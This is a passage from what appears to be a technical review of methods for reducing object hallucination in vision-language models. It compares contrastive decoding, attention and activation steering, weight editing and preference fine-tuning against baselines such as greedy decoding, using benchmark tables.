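The comparison slightly favors the constant, because it was chosen using the same questions it was tested on. A stricter version applies each method's average shift to every question, so nothing is tuned for accuracy. Accuracy then rose to 86.5% for VCD and 86.4% for SID, and fell by 0.1 points for ICD. The variation in VCD's and SID's shifts from question to question was therefore lowering their accuracy. The layer-by-layer analysis covers only one model, so it cannot show whether newer LVLMs behave the same way.

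### Captions, greedy decoding and random noise

A yes-bias cannot explain gains in captions, where the model does not answer "yes" or "no". Bendre and colleagues tested contrastive decoding, the plausibility constraint alone, and greedy decoding by having three models describe 500 COCO images in detail. The table shows CHAIR-S, with the constraint at its usual setting of β = 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
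|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding produced the fewest captions with hallucinations on every model, with half as many model runs as VCD needs. The constraint alone also beat VCD on every model, so VCD's subtraction seems to cancel some of the constraint's benefit. SID did better than the constraint only on LLaVA-1.5.

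The VCD and SID runs in this table used sampling, however. They show that greedy decoding is a better choice than these methods with sampling, but not what the subtraction adds to greedy decoding. *Revisit What You See* (2025) provides that comparison, because it uses greedy decoding for every method:

| Greedy throughout | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 53.8% | 35.2% | 29.4% |
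| VCD | 52.8% | 35.0% | 30.8% |
| SID | 50.6% | 37.6% | 33.0% |

VCD made little difference on any model. SID lowered CHAIR-S by about three points on LLaVA-1.5 but raised it by two to four points on the newer models. SID therefore has a modest benefit on LLaVA-1.5 that greedy decoding does not explain.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise that had the same mean and spread, while keeping the constraint. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 57.2% with VCD itself. For SID, it was 51.5% with matched noise and 51.8% with the real method. Neither method's adjustment outperformed noise under sampling.

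They also looked at individual words in the finished captions. On all three models, each method had raised the logits of hallucinated object words more often than it had lowered them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because raising a word's logit makes the word more likely to appear in the caption, so finished captions over-represent words with raised logits.

A further analysis avoids this problem by examining the ten most probable words at every step, whether or not the model chose them. SID on LLaVA-1.5 showed the intended pattern, raising 59% of the real object words and lowering 61% of the hallucinated ones. No other combination of model and method clearly showed this pattern.

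Counting raised and lowered logits is also a strict test, because raising every logit by the same amount changes nothing. What matters is whether real objects gain more than hallucinated ones. By that standard SID did better, as its average adjustment favoured real objects on all three models:

| SID's mean adjustment | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | +0.51 | −0.19 |
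| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +0.57 | +0.23 |
| InternVL3 8B | +1.08 | +0.43 |

For VCD and ICD, the averages for real and hallucinated objects never differed by more than 0.08. Because these averages pool words from different steps and images, they do not show that the real object gained on the word it was competing with at the same step. They still suggest that SID's subtraction contains a weak signal, even if it did not reduce hallucination on the newer models.

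In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak signal with another contrast. They measured the difference between each word's log-probability when the model had the image and when its visual features were blanked. On captions for 50 images, this difference separated hallucinated words from other words with an AUC of 0.588. On InstructBLIP, the difference was close to zero, which they attribute to the learned queries of its Q-Former.

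### *CONCOR*: real and absent objects side by side

Chen, Li and colleagues designed *CONCOR* to test the subtraction without yes-or-no answers, the plausibility constraint or the influence of earlier text. It consists of multiple-choice questions about 2,000 COCO images. Each question lists five objects, only one of which is in the picture. Of the other four, one often appears with something in the picture, one suits the scene as a whole, one does not suit it, and one is chosen at random. For a picture containing a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife, the options were backpack, person, dining table, zebra and sink.

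At the point where the model is about to answer, Chen, Li and colleagues record the logits of the options in both runs. From these they calculate the contrastive grounding margin (CGM):

- gap for an object = its normal logit − its weakened logit
- CGM = gap for the real object − average gap for the absent objects

Multiplying the CGM by α gives the change in the real object's average lead. In the earlier example of a plate of food, the real bowl lost 1.6 in the weakened run and the absent fork lost 0.2, so the CGM is 1.4 and subtraction helps the bowl. In the case where VCD backfired, the real object lost 0.4 and the absent one lost 1.4, so the CGM is −1.0.

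To reduce the effect of option order, the model answers each question five times with the options rotated. It gets credit if at least three answers are right. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 71.1% without contrastive decoding. The table shows how each method changed that score.

| Method | Mean CGM | Questions with positive CGM | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
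|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD favoured the absent objects more often than the real one, which agrees with Bendre and colleagues' near-chance result. Multiple-choice questions also have no "yes" answer for VCD to favour. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) had already found in *ClearSight* that VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by about 5% on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

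The other three methods corrected far more answers than they spoiled, but they responded differently to a stronger subtraction. ICD makes small adjustments that nearly always favour the real object, so tripling α helped. SID makes larger adjustments that are wrong for about a quarter of the questions, and tripling α amplified those errors. The ranking by CGM stayed the same when Chen, Li and colleagues changed how they chose the absent objects or used images from two other datasets.

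The benefits did not all extend to other models. These are the accuracies with α = 1:

| Model | No contrast | VCD | ICD | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 71.1% | 69.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 87.2% | 85.1% | 87.7% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 47.2% | 41.2% | 41.7% | 50.1% | 71.3% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 21.8% | 20.6% | 12.8% | 31.6% | 39.8% |

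ICD harmed both versions of InstructBLIP. On the larger one, it favoured the real object in only 5.6% of questions. This is surprising because ICD had earlier improved InstructBLIP's POPE scores. A method's effect on yes-or-no questions may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can help a model choose between objects.

A high CGM doesn't guarantee better descriptions either. On AMBER's description task, AvisC raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses that contained a hallucination from 46.4% to 48.0%. SID lowered it to 39.0% and ICD to 40.2%, while VCD left it unchanged.

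Chen, Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on the text the model has already written. When they had the ordinary model continue descriptions begun with AvisC, its hallucination rate rose from 21.3% to 23.3%. Beginnings written with the other methods raised it by about 1.2 points. A method can therefore improve the choice between two objects at one position and still make errors later in the description more likely.

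### Why ICD and SID look better in *CONCOR*

Each POPE question is about one object, so to reduce false claims, a method has to lower "yes" relative to "no" when that object is absent. Among questions the model already answered "yes", SID raises "yes" by an average of 1.61 when the object is absent and 3.11 when it is present. It therefore strengthens hallucinations, though it strengthens correct answers more.

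In *CONCOR*, the objects compete within one question, so an equal boost to all of them cancels out. If SID's boosts on POPE applied to two competing options, the real object would gain 1.5 more than the absent one. The options in *CONCOR* are letters, so the numbers do not transfer directly, but the example shows how the same adjustment can fail on POPE and succeed in *CONCOR*. AvisC is an extreme case. In the questions it corrected, it raised the real object's logit by 17.4 and the strongest absent object's by 16.2.

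For ICD, the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Bendre and colleagues found a slight tendency to push in the right direction, with a difference of 0.11 between hallucinated and correct answers. Chen, Li and colleagues found a mean CGM of 0.39, with positive values for most questions. Both effects are small, and on POPE they are tiny compared with a typical margin of 3.16, but narrow margins are probably more common in multiple-choice questions with several plausible options.

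The relevant measurement depends on the use. A system that answers questions such as "Is there a dog?" needs the shift between "yes" and "no" to be right. When a model writes a caption, words compete with each other, which is closer to what *CONCOR* measures, but the word for the real object also competes with every other way of continuing the sentence.

### Would *CONCOR*'s gains survive greedy decoding?

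The appendix to *CONCOR* lists random sampling at a temperature of 1 for the baseline and all four methods. Chen, Li and colleagues report no greedy results, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain under greedy decoding. They recorded logits before any filtering, so the plausibility constraint did not affect the CGM. But the subtraction alone can make sampling more like greedy decoding.

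Suppose a model gives the real object a probability of 50% and the four absent ones 30%, 10%, 5% and 5%, while the weakened run gives all five the same logit. Subtracting that logit cannot change the order of the options, but with α = 1 the formula also doubles every normal logit, which makes the distribution sharper. The table shows the effect, assuming that the probabilities are the same in all five rotations.

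| Decoding | Probability of the real object | Chance of at least three right answers in five |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Sampling with contrast, α = 1 | 70% | 84% |
| Sampling with contrast, α = 3 | 88% | 99% |
| Greedy, no contrast | Always chosen | 100% |

The contrast greatly improves the score although it adds no information. The CGM is also positive because, with a flat weakened run, it equals the average lead the real object already had. A weakened run that ranks the options in the same order but with smaller gaps would have a similar, milder effect. A positive CGM therefore shows that subtraction widens the real object's lead, but not that it can put the real object ahead when it was behind.

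Sharpening fits the results for ICD and AvisC, whose accuracy rose with α. It cannot fully explain the results for SID, which lost accuracy when α rose to 3. Running the same 2,000 questions with greedy decoding would show how many of the corrected answers the model had already ranked first.

POPE results in the same paper suggest that the missing baseline matters. Chen, Li and colleagues single out AvisC as a genuine improvement because it helped LLaVA-1.5 recognise more of the objects present and give fewer false "yes" answers. Bendre and colleagues ran the same model on the COCO questions with greedy decoding, so the two sets of results can be compared, although differences in set-up may affect the comparison.

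| LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| Sampling with SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| Sampling with AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
| Greedy, no contrast | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% |

Plain greedy decoding did better than AvisC on both kinds of question. Removing random errors would be expected to improve results on both, so such an improvement does not by itself show that AvisC corrected how the model processed the image.

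### Controls for a new method

These studies suggest several controls for any method that changes how a model picks its words:

1. **Greedy decoding.** The method should beat greedy decoding without the method. If it uses sampling, it should also beat the plausibility constraint alone and a lower temperature that sharpens the distribution equally.
2. **A constant push towards "yes" or "no".** Researchers should choose the constant on separate questions. They should also report answers for present and absent objects separately, and include datasets on which the model leans each way.
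3. **Random noise.** Replacing the method's adjustment with noise of the same size should remove the gain.
4. **Spoiled answers.** Yin and colleagues recommend counting the correct answers that a method changes, as well as the errors it fixes.
5. **Open-ended descriptions.** Gains should extend to captions without a loss of coverage.

Some newer work meets part of this standard. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports that its method's gains persist under greedy decoding on POPE and CHAIR.

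*CAST* (2026), which steers the model's attention, shows why a yes-bias control has to work in both directions. On POPE's popular questions, it cut LLaVA-1.5's false "yes" answers from 274 to 120 out of 1,500, but correct "yes" answers also fell, from 1,360 to 1,277. Accuracy rose by about 2.4 points, though a general lean towards "no" could account for some of that. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 54% of these questions, compared with 40% of the popular COCO questions in the tests by Yin and colleagues, so a lean towards "no" can help in one set-up and hurt in another.

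Researchers also need to state how they read the model's answer. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, note that a model's vocabulary contains several tokens for "yes" and "no", with and without a capital letter or a leading space. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5 always produced the capitalised forms with a leading space. A script that compared the logits of the lower-case forms without a space counted 924 of the 1,644 "no" answers to adversarial questions as "yes". This lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers were the same.

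That difference of 6.1 points is larger than the adversarial gains in five of the six mitigation papers Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the six describes its method for reading the answers, so they could not tell whether any of them had this problem. They also tried nine corrections of their own, three of them contrastive, with the reading method held fixed, and none beat the unmodified model.

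## Changing attention, activations or weights inside the model

Some training-free methods change the computation that produces a model's scores, whereas contrastive decoding usually adjusts the scores afterward. The decoder of LLaVA-1.5 7B, for example, has 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in the input, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the result. Activations are the numbers these layers compute for each input, and weights are the fixed numbers the model learned in training. Researchers have tried to reduce hallucination by changing where the heads attend, adding to the activations, and editing the weights.

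### PAI: more attention to the image

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, began by testing the language prior. When a model hallucinated an object in a description, they removed the image, kept the text before the hallucinated word and let the model continue. In all three models they tested, a substantial share of the hallucinated objects appeared again. They also found that LLaVA gives image tokens little attention relative to their number. An image takes up 576 positions in LLaVA's input, compared with 21 for the instruction.

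Their method, PAI, raises attention to the image directly. An attention head computes a raw score for each earlier position, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. PAI changes the raw scores of the image positions before the softmax:

new score = old score + α × |old score|

PAI uses the absolute value because raw scores can be negative. With α = 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 3 and a score of −2 becomes −1, so both positions gain attention. Suppose a head attends to only two positions, an image position with a score of 2 and a text position with a score of 3. The image position's share of attention rises from 27% to 50%. PAI makes this change only for the position that predicts the next word, and does not apply it in the shallowest layers.

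PAI then applies a weak form of contrastive decoding. It runs the model again without the image and combines the two results as 1.1 × normal − 0.1 × text-only. On LLaVA, this step seems to matter little. With a very small attention boost (α = 0.1), CHAIR-S was 47.4%, no better than the unmodified model's 46.2%. At the usual boost, making the subtraction ten times stronger lowered CHAIR-S only from 24.6% to 24.2%.

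Under greedy decoding, PAI lowered CHAIR-S from 46.6% to 24.8% on LLaVA, from 51.2% to 37.6% on Shikra and from 32.8% to 26.3% on MiniGPT-4. Much of VCD's apparent benefit comes from replacing random sampling with something closer to greedy decoding, but that cannot explain PAI's gains. PAI's gains depend on keeping α within a narrow range, as Liu and colleagues showed on LLaVA. F1 in this table compares the objects in a caption with the annotated ones, so it falls when a caption leaves out real objects or invents some.

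| Attention boost α | CHAIR-S | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46.2% | 75.9 |
| 0.2 | 47.4% | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 62.6 |

Softmax is exponential, so a small increase in α can greatly change the balance of attention. The right value also differs between models. MiniGPT-4 has only 32 image tokens, and an α of 0.5 lowered its F1 from 69.4 to 61.5, so Liu and colleagues used 0.2 for that model.

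PAI can also make a model repeat itself. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *AdaIAT*, found that the ratio of distinct words to all words in LLaVA-1.5's captions fell from 0.60 to 0.50 with PAI. They argue that extra attention to the image leaves less for the text already written, so the model retains less information about what it has described and describes the most prominent object again. Repetition can also make a method's CHAIR-I score look better than it should, because the metric counts every mention of a real object.

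OPERA, an earlier method, monitors attention for warning signs without changing it. During beam search it penalises candidate texts whose attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens, a pattern its developers call over-trust, and it can go back and choose different tokens. Its results vary widely. Liu and colleagues measured a small improvement over ordinary beam search on LLaVA, from 46.4% to 44.6%. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) measured 70.4% for OPERA and 57.6% for plain greedy decoding.

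### Boosts that change from word to word

PAI applies the same α to every word. *SAVAA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed boost on 200 AMBER images, using GPT-5-mini to judge individual tokens. The boost removed many of LLaVA-NeXT's hallucinations, but it left others and introduced some new ones. A stronger boost corrected most of those that remained, so no single strength was right for the whole response.

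SAVAA therefore estimates a risk for each word and uses it to set the boost for the next one. The estimate combines two quantities:

- Entropy measures how uncertain the model was. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when every token is equally likely.
- Grounding measures whether the image supports the word. SAVAA applies the model's output layer to each image position, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and takes the highest probability that any position gives to the chosen word.

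The formulas are:

risk = [a × entropy + (1 − a) × (1 − grounding)] ÷ γ, with a maximum of 1

next boost = 1 + (maximum boost − 1) × risk

For LLaVA-NeXT, *a* and γ are both 0.5 and the maximum boost is 1.1. A confident word with an entropy of 0.1 and a grounding of 0.9 has a risk of 0.2, so the next boost is 1.02. If the grounding is 0.05 instead, the risk reaches 1 and the boost is 1.1. A method that used entropy alone would miss the second case. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated a "camera" with almost no uncertainty.

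SAVAA's weak point is that it sets the boost for each token from the risk of the previous one. When the model is about to write "camera" after "a", the boost depends on the risk of "a". SAVAA also multiplies raw scores without PAI's absolute value, so the published formula lowers attention to any image position with a negative score. It also divides the scores of the prompt's text tokens by a constant. On LLaVA-NeXT, SAVAA lowered CHAIR-S from 33.8% to 28.8% with almost no change in F1, while PAI raised CHAIR-S to 39.6%. Removing either the variable boost or the text suppression made the results worse, and the boost contributed more.

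AdaIAT also varies its boost, but it raises attention to the text the model has already generated. Zhong and colleagues chose this approach, which might seem to strengthen the language prior, after comparing 22,015 real and 9,473 hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions. In layers 5 to 18, the average attention to each token of the earlier text was typically 1.5 to 2.5 times higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones. They suggest that this text already contains a condensed version of the image information, in a form the decoder can process more easily than image vectors.

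The simple version, IAT, uses PAI's formula on the earlier text instead of the image. AdaIAT adds two refinements, both of which rely on averages from the labelled captions. The first is a threshold for each layer, halfway between the average attention for hallucinated objects and that for real ones. AdaIAT intervenes only when attention falls below it. The second is a separate strength for each head:

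new weight = old weight × (1 + α × ratio), after which all weights are rescaled to add up to one

The ratio is the head's average attention to earlier text for real objects divided by its average for hallucinated ones. With the chosen α of 6, a head with a ratio of 2 multiplies its attention to earlier text by 13. If the text had 5% of that head's attention, it ends up with about 41%. With a ratio of 1.2, the same 5% would rise to about 30%.

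The table shows Zhong and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 | Distinct words ÷ all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.0% | 13.3% | 77.9 | 0.60 |
| PAI | 31.8% | 7.8% | 77.7 | 0.50 |
| IAT | 29.8% | 9.0% | 76.8 | 0.61 |
| AdaIAT | 31.4% | 8.3% | 79.4 | 0.60 |

AdaIAT matches PAI on hallucination without PAI's repetition. The adaptive parts improve F1 but not CHAIR-S, which is slightly lower with plain IAT. IAT is also sensitive to the choice of layers. When Zhong and colleagues applied it to layers 5 to 31 instead of 5 to 18, CHAIR-S fell to 1.1%, but F1 dropped to 30.3 and only about 4% of the words were distinct.

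### Steering activations

Activation steering leaves attention as it is and adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to what the heads produce. The method of Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, prepares its truthfulness vectors in advance:

1. Take yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from AMBER and SEED, another benchmark, and sort them into four clusters by meaning.
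2. Give the model each question and image twice, once with the correct answer attached and once with a wrong one.
3. Record what every attention head produces at the last token in each case.
4. Subtract the wrong-answer activations from the correct-answer ones and average the differences within each cluster. Principal component analysis then removes minor variation.
5. Store each cluster's vector with the average embedding of its questions, a list of numbers that represents their meaning.

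Suppose an attention head's output has only two numbers. If they average (1.0, 0.4) for correct answers and (0.2, 0.5) for wrong ones, the steering vector is the difference, (0.8, −0.1). Adding it with a strength of 2 turns an output of (0.3, 0.6) into (1.9, 0.4).

The system embeds the user's question, finds the most similar of the four stored embeddings and retrieves the vector paired with it. It adds this vector only to the attention heads where correct and wrong answers differed most. A grid search sets the number of heads and the strength of the added vector. On all four MME tasks, choosing a vector for each question worked better than using one combined vector. On Qwen-VL, the combined vector lowered the position score below the unmodified model's.

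A second vector is meant to strengthen visual perception. The detector YOLOv11 lists the objects in an image, and the system compares the model's activations for the clean image and a sentence naming those objects with its activations for a noised image and a sentence naming absent ones. Because the image and the sentence both change, this vector probably mixes perception with truthfulness. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell from 51.0% to 42.4% with the visual vector alone, to 34.2% with the truthfulness vectors alone and to 30.8% with both.

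The reported gains on yes-or-no questions are also large, but the choice of baseline inflates them. Yin, Chen and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5's total on the four MME tasks rose from 565 to 660. The 565 matches Leng and colleagues' published result for random sampling, whereas Yin, Chen and colleagues ran their own method with greedy decoding (temperature 0). They also report that accuracy on POPE's COCO questions rose from 81.4% to 86.8%, but most of that gain disappears when the result is compared with Bendre and colleagues' greedy baseline.

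| LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE's COCO questions | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (Bendre and colleagues) | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% |
| With steering vectors | 86.6% | about 13% | 86.8% |

Steering thus seems to move the model towards "yes", much as VCD does, and its accuracy is about what Bendre and colleagues got from a constant push towards "yes". Differences in set-up could account for part of the gap. The CHAIR result is more reliable because the unmodified model's CHAIR-S of 51.0% is in the usual range for greedy decoding, but the CHAIR table omits coverage.

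### Projecting hallucination out of the weights

Steering adds its vectors each time the model runs, whereas weight editing changes the weights once, permanently, and adds no computation afterwards. Nullu, a weight-editing method from 2025, finds directions in the model's activations that are associated with hallucination and removes them from the weights.

Researchers usually find such directions using pairs of descriptions of the same image, one faithful and one with hallucinated objects. They run both through the model and subtract the faithful description's average activations from the hallucinated one's. The differences form a table with one row per pair. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the table into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the differences they account for. The top few directions form the hallucination subspace.

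To remove a direction *v* of length one from a weight vector *w*, the edit subtracts the part of *w* that points along *v*:

new w = w − (v · w) × v

If *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *w* is (2, 1), then *v* · *w* is 2 and the new vector, *w* − 2*v*, is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to *v*. The neuron with these weights no longer responds to the part of its input that lies along *v*, and it responds to the rest as before.

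In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach removes too much. A hallucinated description also contains ordinary language and correct statements, and simple subtraction does not cleanly separate these from the invented parts. They found that models edited this way produced more repetitive and less coherent text.

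The MPD method instead applies SVD to the activations of the faithful descriptions, and the top directions approximate the space of grounded content. MPD then takes the activations of the hallucinated descriptions, removes the part within that space and treats the remainder as the hallucination component. It compares this component with the weight vectors in each chosen layer and edits only the most similar vectors.

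Zhu and colleagues prove that the remainder is a more accurate estimate than simple subtraction, provided that grounded content lies entirely within the faithful space and the rest is hallucination plus random noise. The first condition is doubtful in practice because a limited set of captions cannot cover everything a model might correctly describe, and keeping only the top directions leaves out rare content, which MPD could treat as hallucination. The published equations also contain an error, since the text refers to the SVD directions among the activations but the formula uses the ones that combine examples.

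Across the tests, MPD reduced hallucination by 23.4% and kept 97.4% of general ability, as measured on LLaVA-Bench and MME. The loss is small, but the paper's title suggests there is none. MPD also applies the same edit to every question, whereas a steering system can choose a different vector for each one.

### Do models hallucinate because they look too little?

PAI and SAVAA are based on the idea of visual neglect, which is that models hallucinate because they give too little attention to the image. Direct evidence for this comes from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), which reports that LLaVA-1.5 gives image tokens significantly more attention in layers 5 to 18 when it names a real object than when it hallucinates one. Zhong and colleagues found the same in those layers, with attention to the image typically 1 to 1.5 times as high for real objects as for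 hallucinated ones.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, reach the opposite conclusion. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images and found that attention to the image peaks in layers 20 to 27, where real and hallucinated objects received about the same amount. In the supplement, they extend the comparison to LLaVA-1.5 13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL, and again find no statistically significant difference.

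Both findings can be true, since they concern different layers. The remaining disagreement is about which layers determine the word, and the evidence favours the earlier ones. Bendre and colleagues saw mistaken "yes" answers emerge at about layer 12. When Wu and colleagues added steering vectors to different groups of four layers, layers 11 to 14 reduced hallucination, while groups from layer 16 onwards had almost no effect. The model's choice of object may already be fixed by layer 20. Later layers still matter, however, because plain IAT in layers 18 to 31 lowered CHAIR-S from 49.0% to 26.0%, though F1 also fell.

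Some of the gap in the earlier layers could reflect a word's position rather than whether the object is in the image, because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description, when attention to the image has already fallen. Position matters even more for AdaIAT's evidence, which uses attention per token of earlier text. If a head gives that text 20% of its attention, each token gets 1% on average when there are 20 tokens and 0.25% when there are 80. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at similar positions would separate the two effects.

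### What the model sees where it looks

Wang, Yang and colleagues also applied the model's output layer to the activations at the image regions that received the most attention, to see which words it produced. When the model correctly named a suitcase, these included word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it was attending to a blurry patch on the ground, and the words produced there did not suggest a phone. A detector based on this mismatch between the named object and the words identified hallucinated objects with an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for one that used the amount of attention in layers 5 to 18. The words produced from a region are thus more informative than the amount of attention it receives, but the amount is informative too.

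Wang, Yang and colleagues then masked the most-attended regions and had the model describe the image again. About two-thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared. They attribute these to the model misreading an ambiguous part of the image, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that it called a "bowl". They attribute the remaining third, including a microwave in a kitchen that had none, to the language prior. The share attributed to misreading may be too high, because an object can also disappear when the model writes a different caption. Masking random regions would show how often that happens.

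If the two-to-one ratio is roughly right, it helps explain why contrastive decoding does so little, since subtracting a noised run can strengthen a misread object. PAI, which increases attention to the image, did well in Wang, Yang and colleagues' own tests, although it might be expected to have the same weakness. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 49.8% to 29.8%, close to the 26.8% achieved by their method. That method masks suspicious regions and, if the object persists, adds to the model's scores the words that the attended region suggests. On AMBER, PAI cut the share of responses with a hallucination from 32.0% to 18.4%, while coverage barely changed.

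PAI's success does not prove that neglect of the image causes hallucination. IAT reduces hallucination just as much on the same model by raising attention to text, which should make that neglect worse. Either the earlier text carries visual information, as Zhong and colleagues propose, or both methods work for a reason that has little to do with how attention is split between image and text.

### When relying more on the image backfires

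Wu and colleagues tested visual neglect by steering models towards and away from the image. They argue that an image can conflict with two other sources of information, the text in the model's context and the knowledge it acquired in training, and they built a steering vector for each conflict. For the first, they used about a hundred examples, such as a picture of an apple with a prompt that mentions an orange, along with the reverse, so that a general preference for one word would cancel out. For the second, they used pictures that contradict common knowledge. In both cases, they fitted a linear model to predict from a layer's activations how strongly the LVLM favours the answer in the image, and used the linear model's coefficients as the steering vector.

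The table shows CHAIR-S when they added each vector (+1, towards the image) or subtracted it (−1, away from the image).

| Model | Unmodified | Image over text, −1 | Image over text, +1 | Image over knowledge, −1 | Image over knowledge, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% | 67.8% | 36.6% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Shikra | 61.0% | 65.8% | 55.2% | 53.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8% | 41.0% | 53.8% | 50.6% | 48.2% |

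When the image competes with text, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra hallucinate more if they rely more on the text, which is consistent with visual neglect, while Qwen-VL hallucinates less. When the image competes with stored knowledge, Shikra hallucinates less if it relies more on that knowledge. This is plausible for ordinary photographs, where common knowledge is usually right and a blurry detail can mislead.

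These results are evidence against neglect as a general explanation only if the vectors have the same effect in ordinary captions as in the conflicts they were derived from. A vector could also lower CHAIR-S by making descriptions shorter or vaguer. Wu and colleagues' full method, which picks a direction and strength for each model, reduced CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 to 35.8% without lowering F1. Hallucination was still lower when they compared only the first 64 tokens of each caption. On AMBER, though, the method reduced coverage from 49.4% to 46.7%.

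*Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) describes two attention patterns that accompany hallucination, too much focus on text and too much focus on the image, and proposes balancing attention between text and image. That would fit both PAI's success on LLaVA-1.5 and its failure on some newer models, where a boost could push attention too far towards the image.

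## Fine-tuning on faithful data, from human feedback to the model's own corrections

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, raises the probability of example answers word by word. LRV-Instruction, a dataset from 2023, balances positive instructions, about things in the image, with negative ones, about things that are not there. GPT-4 helped write the examples. Without negative examples, a model is rarely trained on cases where the right answer is that the object is missing.

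Supervised examples show a model what to write, but not which of its own statements to avoid. Sun and colleagues, who created MMHal-Bench, used reinforcement learning from human feedback to address this in LLaVA-RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the LVLM to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Sun and colleagues also gave the reward model factual information about each image, so that fluent but false answers would score worse.

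Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that LLaVA-RLHF raised the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 34.7% to 46.6% on LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 31.8% to 38.6% on the 13B version. But CHAIR-S fell on the 13B model, from 51.0% to 44.7%.

Most later projects use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer without a separate reward model. They differ mainly in where the pairs come from. For RLHF-V, people corrected the hallucinated parts of about 1,400 model answers. For RLAIF-V, the model being trained wrote both answers, and a stronger LVLM judged which contained fewer errors. RLAIF-V reduced the AMBER hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B to 16.2% with 16,000 pairs. With RLAIF-V, however, both answers can contain the same hallucination, in which case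 the pair does not train the model to avoid it.

### How DPO learns from a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That goal is to earn a high reward without moving far from the original model, with distance measured by KL divergence. They showed that the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e* raised to the power of reward ÷ β, then rescales the results to add up to one. Rearranging this equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. The rescaling factor is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels out. The result is:

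reward = β × (log-probability under the trained model − log-probability under the reference model)

loss = −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected answer)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model made before training. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how strongly the method discourages the trained model from moving away from this copy. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two rewards.

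Suppose a photograph shows broccoli in a bowl. The preferred description mentions only the broccoli and the bowl, and the rejected one adds a fork. The table shows the natural logarithm of each description's probability before training and after two possible outcomes of training, with β = 0.1.

| Stage | Faithful description | Description with the fork | Reward gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.69 |
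| Outcome A | −16 | −24 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Outcome B | −22 | −30 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

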